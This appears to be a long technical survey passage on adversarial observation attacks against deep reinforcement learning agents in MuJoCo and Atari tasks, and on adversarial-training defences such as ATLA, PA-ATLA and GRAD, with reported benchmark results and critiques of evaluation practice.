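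For the "imitator" row, the researchers recorded the agent's states and actions for 100 episodes, trained a second network to copy its behaviour, and ran MAD on the copy. This attack, called Snooping, needs no access to the agent's weights. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah it did slightly more damage than MAD on the real network, so keeping the weights secret would have given these agents little protection.

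SA-RL beats PA-AD on HalfCheetah, although both methods have the same optimum in theory. PA-AD therefore missed the worst case there, and SA-RL probably did too. PA-AD's advantage is largest on Ant, where the observation has 111 numbers, compared with 17 for HalfCheetah.

The difference between attacks is much larger when the agent observes images. Sun and colleagues attacked an ordinary DQN agent in Pong with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level. MinBest lowered the agent's score from 21 to −10, while an attack aimed at the action with the lowest Q-value lowered it only to 14. With the same number of training steps, PA-AD lowered the score to −21 and SA-RL only to 20. In RoadRunner, with a budget of 0.0005, PA-AD lowered the score from 46,278 to 0 and SA-RL only to 43,615. Changes this small, like the smallest perturbations that Huang and colleagues used, work only if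 they are made inside the software.

### A sound test

A tester should run many different attacks and report the lowest average reward, because no attack is the strongest on every agent. Zhang and colleagues (2021) also trained ordinary PPO agents with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network. On HalfCheetah, the agent's average reward fell from 5,609 to 2,899 under Robust Sarsa and to −886 under the learned adversary. On Walker2d, Robust Sarsa was the stronger attack, with an average reward of 1,259 compared with 1,523 under the learned adversary.

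Each attack also needs to be tried with several settings, because a badly tuned adversary can make an agent look robust. For every agent they reported, the researchers trained 30 critics for Robust Sarsa and about 100 to 200 learned adversaries. They varied the adversaries' learning rates from about 0.3 to 3 times a reference value, tried both fixed and falling learning rates, and changed how strongly training encouraged random exploration. They then reported the lowest result.

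Taking the minimum of so many averages slightly exaggerates the damage, because some averages are low by luck. For Ant, the standard deviation between episodes was 436, so an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 62. If 200 adversaries were all equally strong, the lowest average would be about 170 below their true average. That is small compared with a fall from 5,687 to −872, but it could matter when two defences score within a few hundred points of each other. Running the adversary with the lowest average again on new episodes, and reporting the new average, removes the bias.

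Test results depend on the training run as well as the attack. Reinforcement learning produces quite different agents when only the random seed changes, so a developer who reports the best one is partly reporting luck. The 2021 study trained 21 agents for each method and task, attacked all of them with noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, and ranked them by their lowest reward. It then tested only the median agent against the learned adversaries. This saves thousands of training runs, but the median agent under the quicker attacks may not be the median under the strongest one. A developer who plans to deploy a particular agent needs to test that agent, even if it isn't the median.

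Finally, the attack must take the defence into account. For agents with an LSTM, the researchers gave the learned adversary an LSTM as well. Image classification has many examples of defences that were tested without such attacks and later broken. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites work in which more advanced attacks broke 13 recently published defences. It also proposes a greedy worst-case reward, which uses verified bounds instead of attacks.

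A defence that filters the observation is easy to test incorrectly. If the attacker computes gradients for the policy alone, the filter may remove the perturbation before the policy receives it. An *adaptive* attack finds perturbations that survive the filter by computing gradients through the filter and the policy together, or by approximating them if the filter has no usable gradient. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested JPEG compression, median filtering and added noise against both kinds of attack. Compression and median filtering recovered the most reward against non-adaptive attacks, but lost much of that benefit against adaptive ones. Added noise lost less, mainly because it had recovered little.

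### The strongest attacks and the 2026 benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2026 make attacks on reinforcement learning agents easier to compare, but neither includes a planning adversary. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) provide a software library with FGSM, PGD and JSMA, an attack that alters only the few most influential input numbers. They tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence on a moon-landing task and a motorway-driving task, running 115,200 episodes in total. Each score is the average reward over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the unattacked reward, so 1 means no loss.

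That average can hide a large loss of reward at a single budget. An agent that keeps its full reward up to a budget of 0.025 but earns nothing at 0.05 would still score 0.75. On the landing task, the DQN agent scored 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD. The FGSM score could reflect a loss of about 83% at the largest budget and none at the smaller ones, or milder losses spread over several budgets.

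Surprisingly, FGSM did more damage than PGD. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single gradient step is enough to cross a sensitive decision boundary, but this doesn't explain why ten steps did less damage. The step size may be partly responsible. Their PGD takes ten steps of ε/10, so an input value that moves nine steps one way and one step back ends only 0.8ε from where it started, whereas FGSM always moves it the full ε. Testing PGD with larger steps, clipping, and several random starting points would show whether its settings made it too weak.

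The PPO agent on the landing task scored 1.28 under FGSM, 1.43 under PGD and 1.47 under JSMA. Mohan and colleagues rightly say that these scores do not show robustness. The agent had learned the task badly, with a best average of 122.5 compared with 273.4 for DQN, and small perturbations sometimes improved its play. On the driving task, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, as would an agent that ignored its observations. A tester should check whether such an agent's actions depend on its observations before treating it as robust.

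*RoAd-RL* also tests defences that process the observation after the attack. Averaging the last three observations raised one agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. The attack had access to the policy but not to the averaging step, so an adaptive attacker might reduce or eliminate this gain.

*ARB4WM* covers agents with a world model, a learned simulation of how the environment responds to actions. Its four agents belong to the Dreamer family and control simulated robots from camera images in 20 tasks. They carry a memory from frame to frame, so an altered image can affect decisions even after the attack stops. The benchmark uses single-step and ten-step gradient attacks with five objectives: changing the action distribution, as MAD does; making the actions more random; lowering the predicted value; disturbing the memory; and making the memory differ from the world model's prediction.

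Lowering the predicted value did the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, making the actions more random did in 28, MAD's objective in 12, and the objectives aimed at the memory and the world model in 4 each. The value attack's success is surprising because it minimises V at the perturbed observation, the objective that fails for PPO. Zhang, Tan and colleagues point to the critic's role in evaluating imagined futures, but a separate part of the agent chooses the actions during a test. A likelier explanation is that both parts use the same internal features, so a perturbation that distorts them for the critic also affects the choice of actions. The PPO agents had separate policy and value networks, which share no such features.

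The timing of an attack also affects how much damage it does. On four of the tasks, R2-Dreamer, the most robust agent overall, scored 0.44 when the value attack altered every frame, on a scale where 1 is the maximum reward. It scored 0.68 when the attack covered only the first half of the episode and 0.74 when it covered only the second half. When the attack altered every second frame, the score was 0.68, and with every fourth frame it was 0.89, which suggests that a few unaltered frames in a row let the agent correct its memory. A test that alters only occasional frames can therefore miss most of the weakness.

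All five objectives treat each frame as a separate problem, so the benchmark probably underestimates what an adversary that plans ahead could do. The *ARB4WM* paper describes a method called WMAttack that automates part of the tester's work by searching over attack types, numbers of steps, restarts and schedules. It finds stronger attacks than researchers had picked by hand.

SA-RL and PA-AD remain the standard strong tests for attacks within a fixed budget. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) names these two as the adaptive attacks trained by reinforcement learning, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PA-AD as the more efficient successor to SA-RL's learned adversary. For agents that observe a short list of numbers, a tester should run both, along with Robust Sarsa. PA-AD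 is the better choice for Atari agents because SA-RL hardly works on images.

There is no equally well-tested standard attack for robots that act on camera images. *SEBA* (2025) notes that earlier attacks on image-based agents covered only Atari-style games with a short list of actions. It presents an attack for continuous control that doesn't need the agent's weights. A developer who has the weights can add the five objectives from *ARB4WM* and train a PA-AD director in its continuous-action form. Sun and colleagues tested that form only on agents that observe lists of numbers rather than images.

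## Training on gradient-based perturbations

The simplest form of adversarial training adds a quick attack, such as FGSM, PGD or the critic attack, to an ordinary training run. The learning algorithm stays the same and only its observations change:

1. The environment produces the true state s.
2. With probability p, the program attacks the agent's current network and obtains a false observation ŝ from B(s). Otherwise ŝ = s.
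3. The agent chooses its action from ŝ.
4. The environment returns a reward and a next state, both of which depend on s.
5. The program stores ŝ with the action, the reward and the next observation, which the attack may also have altered.
6. DQN or PPO updates the network from the stored experience, and the next attack targets the updated network.

Because step 5 stores ŝ, the update links the false observation to the reward the action earned, which teaches the network how to act when it sees ŝ. If the program stored s instead, the attack would change only which states the agent visits. Venkatesh and colleagues found that this alone gave hardly any protection on small tasks. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2021 work with learned adversaries, also got worse results when they trained the agent on s.

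A developer has to choose the share of steps to attack, the budget and the attack's objective. Developers commonly attack either half of the steps or all of them. An agent attacked at every step never trains on clean observations, so its natural reward may suffer. The timing of the attacks also matters. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, attacked a Pong agent with FGSM only when its value estimate was high, about 120 frames per episode. This did much more damage than attacking every tenth frame, about 125 per episode. Training that picks steps at random therefore makes many of its attacks at moments when a wrong move does little harm.

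The perturbation budget can start at full size, rise gradually from zero, or stay at zero until the agent has learned the task. The attack's objective depends on what the algorithm learns. For DQN, developers usually choose perturbations that make the agent's preferred action less likely, while algorithms with a Q-function allow the critic attack.

### The trials of 2017

Kos and Song trained an agent to play Pong perfectly using A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate from several copies of the game at once. They then continued training with either random noise or FGSM perturbations on every frame. Once the agent played well again, they froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM perturbations of size 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

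The agent withstood some of these attacks when it was retrained with enough noise or a large enough FGSM budget. Agents retrained with FGSM also withstood attacks with budgets much larger or smaller than the one used in training. Kos and Song called the results preliminary and warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed. They tested with the same one-step attack they had used in training, so the results don't show whether the agent had become robust in general.

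In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) asked whether attacks during training would ruin a DQN agent or whether the agent would adapt. The FGSM attacks began when the agents had nearly finished learning Pong or Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball. The attacks perturbed each observation with probability p, using a budget of 0.004, about one grey level.

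When each observation was perturbed with probability 0.2 or 0.4, the scores fell and then recovered. In Breakout, with a probability of 0.8 or 1, they didn't recover before the experiment ended. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery starts only once the replay memory holds enough perturbed observations for the random training batches to reflect the attack. This explains the delay but not the failures, because the memory fills with perturbed observations fastest when the probability is 1. A more likely explanation for the failures is that the agents needed some clean frames to keep scoring while they adapted.

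Behzadan and Munir also report that agents trained under attack were more robust afterwards. The gain was limited. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Pong score under attack rose from −21 to −5, which is still a losing score.

Two other early projects dealt with continuous control. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues trained agents on a few simple tasks with FGSM-based perturbations. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, criticised that work because its attack minimised the squared size of the control signal, which doesn't necessarily harm the agent most. They also objected that the study compared the best of several agents instead of their average.

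Pattanaik and colleagues used their own critic attack to train agents on pole balancing, a car-on-a-hill task, Hopper and HalfCheetah. They trained the agents with double DQN, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns a Q-function and a policy for continuous actions. They reasoned that an agent misled into bad actions experiences the worst courses of events and can learn from them.

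They tested this by changing physical parameters of the simulation, such as mass and friction, and reported a significant improvement across a wide range of values. Learning to recover from bad positions could well help a robot that is heavier than expected. However, the observations stayed accurate in this test, so it gives little evidence about robustness to false ones.

### The 2020 tests

Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of training against stronger attacks in 2020. For Atari, they trained DQN agents with half the frames under attack, following Behzadan and Munir, then attacked them with ten-step PGD at a budget of 1/255 after training. The table shows average scores over 50 episodes.

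| Game | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, PGD | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 10.1 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,126 | 9 |

The adversarially trained agents scored lower without an attack and did not score higher under attack. In a fourth game, RoadRunner, the trained agent scored 22,944 without an attack and 14 under PGD. Slow learning may explain some of the lost natural reward, since Zhang and colleagues trained for 6 million frames and note that most DQN papers use 20 million. It is a less convincing explanation for the scores under attack, because the trained agents already played Pong and Freeway well enough for an attack to lower their scores substantially. The Pong score fell to −21 under PGD but only to −5 in Behzadan and Munir's earlier work, possibly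 because they tested with one-step FGSM.

The results for PPO looked even worse. A Hopper agent trained with half of its steps under attack scored 174 without an attack and 42 under the strongest one, compared with 3,168 and 734 for the ordinary agent. When every training step was under attack, the scores were 6.1 and 3.6, which suggests that the agent fell almost immediately. Even without an attack, both adversarially trained agents had negative scores on Walker2d, and the better one scored 234 on Humanoid, compared with 5,271 for the ordinary agent.

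These numbers are weak evidence against adversarial training in general because the training attack minimised V(ŝ), an objective that the same paper describes as wrong for this setting.

The attack was also too weak to easily explain the collapse. It lowered the ordinary Walker2d agent's score only from 4,620 to 4,589, yet an agent trained with the attack on half of the steps scored −11 even when it was not attacked. An attack that barely affects a trained agent could still disrupt one early in training, but a fault in the set-up seems at least as likely. The paper describes repeated training runs for ordinary PPO and for its own method, but not for this baseline, so an unlucky run may also have contributed.

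The paper's DDPG comparison is inconclusive. Its main table lists the same natural rewards for the undefended agents and for those attacked on half of their steps, but the appendix gives different figures for the latter, which looks like a copying error.

### The 2021 rerun

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues again trained PPO agents with a critic attack and tested them against SA-RL, their learned adversary. The table compares the median agents with undefended ones at the same budgets as before.

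| Task | Agent | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Undefended | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper | Adversarially trained | 2,755 | 2,265 | 1,219 | 291 |
| Walker2d | Undefended | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d | Adversarially trained | 4,058 | 2,840 | 1,713 | 733 |
| HalfCheetah | Undefended | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarially trained | 5,241 | 2,910 | 1,602 | 447 |
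| Ant | Undefended | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant | Adversarially trained | 3,469 | 2,346 | 1,289 | −672 |

Training no longer collapses, and the Hopper agent keeps 87% of the undefended agent's natural reward, compared with about 5% for the 2020 version. Attacking PPO during training therefore does not inevitably cause collapse. The defended agents still lose natural reward, from 9% on Walker2d to 39% on Ant.

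Whether the training helped depends on the attack used in testing. Under Robust Sarsa, the trained agents do better than the undefended ones on all four tasks. Under SA-RL, they do worse on Hopper and Walker2d, much better on HalfCheetah and slightly better on Ant, where trained and undefended agents alike still travel backwards. A tester who had run every attack in the study except SA-RL would have concluded that the defence worked on all four tasks.

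The differences on Hopper and HalfCheetah are far larger than the variation between episodes could explain. On Walker2d, the difference of 353 is only about twice its standard error, so it is less certain. Each row describes a single agent, and another set of 21 training runs might have a somewhat different median.

Training on gradient-based perturbations also made these agents more sensitive to random noise, which requires no knowledge of the network. In the random-noise column, noise reduces the undefended Ant agent's reward by 7% and the trained agent's by 32%. On HalfCheetah, the reductions are 23% and 44%.

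### Attacks that are too weak or misdirected

The Hopper agent trained against the critic attack scored 2,681 under that attack, almost as much as its natural reward of 2,755, but only 291 under SA-RL. The critic attack computes each perturbation without accounting for later ones, so training gave the agent no practice against sequences of perturbations that work together.

Kos and Song's plots of an agent's actions suggest how an agent can resist the attack it was trained on without becoming robust in general. They perturbed one Pong frame by varying amounts along the FGSM direction and a random perpendicular direction, then coloured each point by the action the agent chose. After retraining, the regions where the agent chose the same action were no larger or smoother, and if anything were more fragmented, so small steps in other directions could still change the action. The plots cover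 only one frame, but they are consistent with the later finding that stronger attacks defeat adversarially trained agents.

More gradient steps don't help if they push the agent toward a harmless action. Kos and Song checked Pong's six actions by hand and found that they have only three distinct effects: doing nothing, moving up and moving down. Training on a perturbation that only swaps one action for an equivalent one teaches the agent almost nothing about how to avoid missing the ball.

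The quality of the gradient in the critic attack depends on the critic. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by testing Robust Sarsa with and without its penalty on sudden changes in Q. The attack left the ordinary Hopper agent with a reward of 2,757 without the penalty and 779 with it. On Walker2d, the rewards were 2,225 and 914. But on Humanoid, the attack did more damage without the penalty, leaving a reward of 716 compared with 1,036.

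Those critics learned from a fixed policy. During adversarial training, the agent's policy changes while the critic is learning, and the critic's early estimates are close to arbitrary. The attack may then produce perturbations that are little better than noise.

Training can also make the gradients less useful for finding harmful observations. An agent's reward under the training attack rises if the agent learns to act well on those observations, but it also rises if the network's gradients stop leading the attack to them. The learning curve looks the same in both cases. A developer can tell them apart during the run by periodically saving a copy of the agent and testing it with an attack that doesn't use its gradients, such as SA-RL.

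### Attacks that are too strong

Stronger attacks create the opposite problem, because an agent that fails whatever it does can't tell good actions from bad ones. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published in January 2026, illustrates this with a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a badly distorted observation on open ground, but the same distortion may make the bridge impossible to cross, even with unlimited training. If the bridge is the only route to the goal, a fixed perturbation budget small enough to let the agent cross will be too small to teach it much elsewhere.

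The paper's solution is to vary the size of the attack from state to state. It defines an attack as α-reward-preserving if the best policy for dealing with that attack can still achieve

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [ Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ].

Q_clean is the best achievable return without an attack, and Q_worst is the best achievable return under the strongest attack allowed. If Q_clean is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, the best achievable return under the attack must be at least 68. Any attack within the budget qualifies when α = 0, while α = 1 allows only attacks that don't lower the best achievable return.

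The value of α also determines how much natural reward the agent should give up for safety. When the attack uses nearly all of its allowance, a safer action is better only if its gain in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times its loss without an attack. For α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so a detour that loses 10 points without an attack is worthwhile if it saves more than 15 in the worst case. For α = 0.3 the factor is about 0.43, so saving just over 4 points is enough.

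Nobody can compute these values exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates them. A one-step gradient attack provides the direction of the perturbation. A separate network estimates the agent's return at each of 40 candidate sizes, and the method sets the limit at the largest size that should preserve the required share of the reward. It then draws the actual size at random, with a 99% chance of staying below that limit. The average draw is about 22% of the limit, but an occasional larger one gives the agent a harder test. A slowly updated copy of the agent replaces the unknown best policy in these estimates, so the method can't guarantee that the required share is preserved.

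The experiments used HalfCheetah and an agent trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns a policy and a Q-function together. After 20 million steps of ordinary training, the agent trained for another 30 million under attack. Agents with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across the full range of test attacks, and 0.6 worked best.

Agents trained with a fixed attack size did well against attacks of that size but were less robust to much smaller or larger ones. Drawing the size uniformly at random during training gave broader protection. The agent with α = 0.6 did better than those agents under attack and kept more of its natural reward. In some additional tests, however, an agent trained for a particular attack size did slightly better at that size.

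This is good evidence that adjusting the attack's size can improve a training run, but it comes from one task with three runs per setting. HalfCheetah is a mild test of the bridge problem because an episode doesn't end when the robot falls over. The test attacks were random perturbations and one-step gradient attacks, not Robust Sarsa or a learned adversary. In the 2021 rerun, the trained Hopper agent looked much better than the undefended one until it faced the SA-RL attack. The method still uses the usual gradient attack to choose the perturbation's direction, so a misleading critic can still point the perturbation the wrong way.

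### Data that shift with the policy

An attack can become outdated during training because the agent keeps changing. DQN's replay memory keeps observations perturbed for earlier versions of the network. In the 2020 Atari tests, the memory held 200,000 steps, so the network could be learning from perturbations that were no longer effective against it. A developer can avoid this by also storing the clean observations and perturbing them again at each update, but this takes more computation. SA-DQN, which adds a robustness penalty to DQN's usual loss, also computes its perturbations at each update.

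PPO discards old experience, so its perturbations are nearly up to date, but it cannot reuse good episodes from earlier in training. In the 2020 tests, each round of PPO used 2,048 steps. If an attacked Hopper agent falls after six steps, one round contains about 340 falls and no practice at steady hopping. PPO then updates the policy using only that batch, and if the agent still falls as quickly, the next batch will be no better. Starting from a trained agent, raising the perturbation budget gradually and leaving some episodes free of attacks make this cycle less likely.

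*Reward-Preserving Attacks* warns that the shift can also make the network that chooses the attack's size inaccurate as the agent reaches unfamiliar states. The network may then select no perturbation at all or always the largest one, and the agent can lose the robustness it had gained, or even its ordinary skill. The method therefore keeps training this network on new experience. It weights each step by the probability that the slowly updated copy would have chosen the same action, divided by the probability that the current agent would. The weights correct for differences in how the two policies choose actions, but not in which states they reach, so the estimates can still be poor in states the agent has just begun to visit.

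## Training against a learned adversary

An agent trained on gradient attacks gets no practice against a planned sequence of perturbations. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tried to provide it by training an SA-RL adversary alongside the agent, a method they called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA).

### How the alternation works

The agent and the adversary are separate neural networks, and PPO trains both. Each cycle has four steps:

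1. Freeze the adversary and let the agent play a batch of steps. At each step, the adversary turns the true state s into a false observation ŝ, and the agent acts on ŝ.
2. Update the agent from the false observations, the actions it chose and the rewards it received.
3. Freeze the updated agent and let it play another batch. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's.
4. Update the adversary from the true states, its perturbations and its rewards, then begin the next cycle.

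Zhang and colleagues gave each side one update per cycle and didn't tune that number. Short turns stop either side from getting far ahead, but half of the simulator steps go to training the adversary. The agent sometimes needed a stronger incentive to explore at random than it did in ordinary training.

Step 2 has to use ŝ. Suppose Hopper's torso leans forward and the adversary shows it upright. The agent applies a torque that suits an upright torso, and the figure falls. An update based on ŝ makes that torque less likely when the agent sees an upright torso. An update based on s would make it less likely when the agent sees a forward lean, although the agent saw no lean. This mismatch probably explains why agents did worse when Zhang and colleagues trained them on the true states.

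An agent that reacts only to the current observation can't tell a false upright reading from a true one, so it must choose a torque that is tolerable in both cases. A recurrent policy can sometimes do better by using earlier observations, as in any partially observable task. If the last ten readings showed the torso tipping forward and the agent did nothing to correct it, a sudden upright reading is suspect. The recurrent agents in the study used an LSTM with 64 units, and training backpropagated errors through up to 100 steps.

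### Results on the four robot tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA agents with a plain network, an LSTM, and an LSTM plus a smoothness term. The smoothness term penalises the largest change in the agent's behaviour that a perturbation within the budget can cause. They estimate this change with two noisy gradient steps. In the table, the first number is the natural reward and the second is the lowest of the average rewards under six attacks, including SA-RL. Each result is for the median agent of 21 trained.

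| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, plain | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO, recurrent | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| ATLA, plain | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA, recurrent | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA, recurrent, with smoothness term | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

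Even the plain ATLA agents beat the agents trained on critic attacks, whose lowest rewards were 291, 733, 447 and −672. The plain ATLA agents lost between 14% and 30% of their natural reward. The recurrent ATLA agents lost less, and their natural reward increased on Hopper.

When trained without an adversary, the recurrent PPO agents are about as fragile as those without memory, presumably because nothing in ordinary training teaches them to discount unreliable observations. Adding memory to ATLA raises the lowest reward on every task, most of all on Walker2d.

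Training against the learned adversary helped much less on Ant, where the lowest rewards were 33 with a plain network and 716 with a recurrent one. On Walker2d, plain ATLA doubled the lowest reward, recurrent ATLA tripled it, and the smoothness term then added almost nothing. The Hopper results fell in between. The difference probably comes from the network rather than from the route the agent takes. The Ant agent observes 111 numbers, so many small input changes can add up to a large change in action. Under MAD, an attack designed to change the agent's behaviour as much as possible, the recurrent Ant agent scored 3,800 without ATLA and 3,903 with it, so training against the adversary had barely made the network less sensitive. With the smoothness term, the score was 5,240.

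A plain PPO agent with a smoothness penalty and no adversary had a lowest reward of 2,511 on Ant, more than three times that of recurrent ATLA. The experiment doesn't include a recurrent agent with the smoothness penalty and no adversary, so it can't show how much of the final 3,765 comes from the learned adversary and how much from memory.

Smoothness also has limits. On HalfCheetah, the smoothness-only agent kept a reward of 3,028 under attack, but its natural reward was only 3,632, about half that of ordinary PPO. On Hopper, no weight on the penalty brought the agent up to ATLA's level under attack, and the largest weight cut its natural reward to 1,436. Zhang and colleagues write that plain ATLA also beats the smoothness-only agent on Hopper and Walker2d, but their own figures contradict this. Plain ATLA scored 976 on Hopper and 2,213 on Walker2d, while the smoothness-only agent scored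 1,076 and 2,908. Only the recurrent version of ATLA beats the smoothness-only agent on both tasks.

### A stronger adversary in training

Sun and colleagues replaced SA-RL with their own PA-AD attack and called the result PA-ATLA. The table compares it with the strongest version of ATLA, which is recurrent and includes the smoothness term.

| Task | Training | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
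|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

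PA-ATLA has a higher natural reward and a higher worst-case reward than ATLA on all four tasks. On Hopper, its worst-case lead (1,529 against 1,232) is smaller than its lead under PA-AD, because SA-RL is the attack that lowers its reward most. The gain is largest on Ant, which would be expected if SA-RL had been too weak an adversary to train against in a task with so many inputs. Even with half the usual training, a PA-ATLA agent on Ant earned 2,403 under PA-AD, while an ATLA agent with the same short training earned −18.

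PA-AD works with image inputs, so PA-ATLA also works on Atari games. Sun and colleagues tested it on BankHeist with A2C, a close relative of the A3C algorithm. An ordinary agent scored 1,228 without an attack, 436 under PA-AD at a budget of 1/255, and 284 at 3/255. The PA-ATLA agent scored 1,076, 862 and 757 in the same three conditions. An agent trained with a smoothness penalty instead of an adversary scored 1,029, 836 and 644, so PA-ATLA's advantage is clear only at the larger budget. Two agents trained on gradient attacks were also more robust than the ordinary one, scoring 704 and 529 at 1/255, but they lost more reward than the PA-ATLA agent when there was no attack. Results from one game are weak evidence about Atari games in general.

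### Fitting the adversary met in training

The robot results also show agents adapting to the type of attacker they trained with. On all four tasks, the ATLA agent scores higher than the PA-ATLA agent under SA-RL and lower under PA-AD. ATLA's advantages under SA-RL are small, between 71 and 243 points, and each is only about twice its standard error. PA-ATLA's advantages under PA-AD exceed 1,000 points on every task. Sun and colleagues themselves warn that an agent may learn to handle the specific type of attacker it trains with.

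In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe a PA-ATLA agent in Walker2d that learned to jump on one leg, which they consider a possible sign of overfitting to one attacker. An agent trained with WocaR, their own method based on computed bounds, lowered its body instead. The gait alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because hopping could be a sound way to stay upright when observations are unreliable, and the cross-tests between SA-RL and PA-AD are stronger evidence.

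An imperfect adversary also makes the agent look safer than it is. Liang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the optimal attacker, so an agent's reward against a learned attacker can overstate its reward under the worst attack. On Ant, the ATLA agent kept a reward of 3,765 in a test that included hundreds of adversaries, but the PA-AD attack then cut it to 220.

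The same weakness affects training, where it is harder to notice. A tester can train 200 adversaries and report the strongest, but an ATLA run has one adversary with one set of learning rates. Sun and colleagues tried 216 settings for SA-RL against an ordinary Walker2d agent. Only one reduced the reward to between 1,000 and 2,000, while most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the natural reward of 4,472. A developer who picks a setting carelessly may therefore be training against a nearly harmless adversary, and the high reward during training would look like robustness. About a fifth of the 216 PA-AD settings reduced the reward to below 2,000. In Zhang and colleagues' ATLA runs, the chosen learning rate for the adversary's policy ranged from 0.00001 on Ant to 0.01 on Hopper, so a setting that works on one task is a poor guide to another.

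### Why the alternation may not settle

Alternation can also cycle. In the three-state ring, an agent without memory regains its 100 by swapping its responses to S1 and S2, but it drops back to 0 once the adversary adapts. Its best reply is then to swap the responses back. If each side trains fully before the other resumes training, this repeats forever, and the agent never reaches the coin-tossing policy that would guarantee it 50.

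With small updates and neural networks, the swings are less regular. Zhang and colleagues report that ATLA reliably converges in all their tasks, but saved copies of their strongest agents show large swings in reward during training. On Hopper, the average reward under the Robust Sarsa attack was 1,089 after 60% of training, 3,181 after 80% and 2,244 at the end. On Walker2d, it was 1,744 after 40%, 739 after 60% and 3,239 at the end. Ordinary training noise could explain some of this. Whatever the cause, the last copy may not be the best, so a developer has reason to save copies throughout the run and attack several of them.

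*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) provides a convergence theorem for training against a nearly optimal adversary. It concerns the gradient of the worst-case return, which is zero when no small change to the policy would help. After K updates, the average squared size of this gradient is at most

c₁/√K + c₂δ,

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the task and the networks, and δ measures how far the adversary falls short of the strongest one. The first term shrinks with longer training, but the second doesn't. Even with δ = 0, the theorem promises only a policy that small changes can't improve, which may be far from the best one. The proof also assumes that the adversary's problem has a smooth, bowl-shaped optimum nearby, and deep networks needn't satisfy that.

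### Keeping many adversaries and many policies

One way to stop the circling is to keep the old opponents. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, adapt a method from game theory called policy space response oracles. Their version, GRAD, maintains a list of agent policies and a list of adversaries:

1. Play every policy against every adversary and record the average rewards in a table.
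2. Find the equilibrium of that table, a pair of mixtures from which neither side gains by changing its own.
3. Train a new policy against adversaries drawn from their mixture, and a new adversary against policies drawn from theirs.
4. Add both to the lists and repeat.

In the ring, the first rounds would produce the two opposite policies and the two adversaries that defeat them. An agent that picks one of the two policies at random for each episode averages 50 against either adversary. A third adversary that always shows S1 cuts this average to about 17 for episodes that begin in S1. Training then adds this adversary to the list, and the next policy has to perform well against all three.

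Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium in tasks with a fixed number of steps and possible actions, provided that each new policy or adversary is close to the best reply. Only finitely many deterministic policies exist in such tasks, so the lists can't grow forever, but in the worst case the method has to add all of them. The proof doesn't cover the experiments, which use robots with continuous torques.

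GRAD's *temporally coupled* adversaries must keep each perturbation within ε, as usual, and change it by no more than a smaller amount ε̄ from one step to the next. The second limit is intended to make the perturbations resemble real disturbances. Wind that pushes a robot to the left at one moment, for example, will probably push it in a similar direction at the next. The experiments mostly set ε̄ to ε/5.

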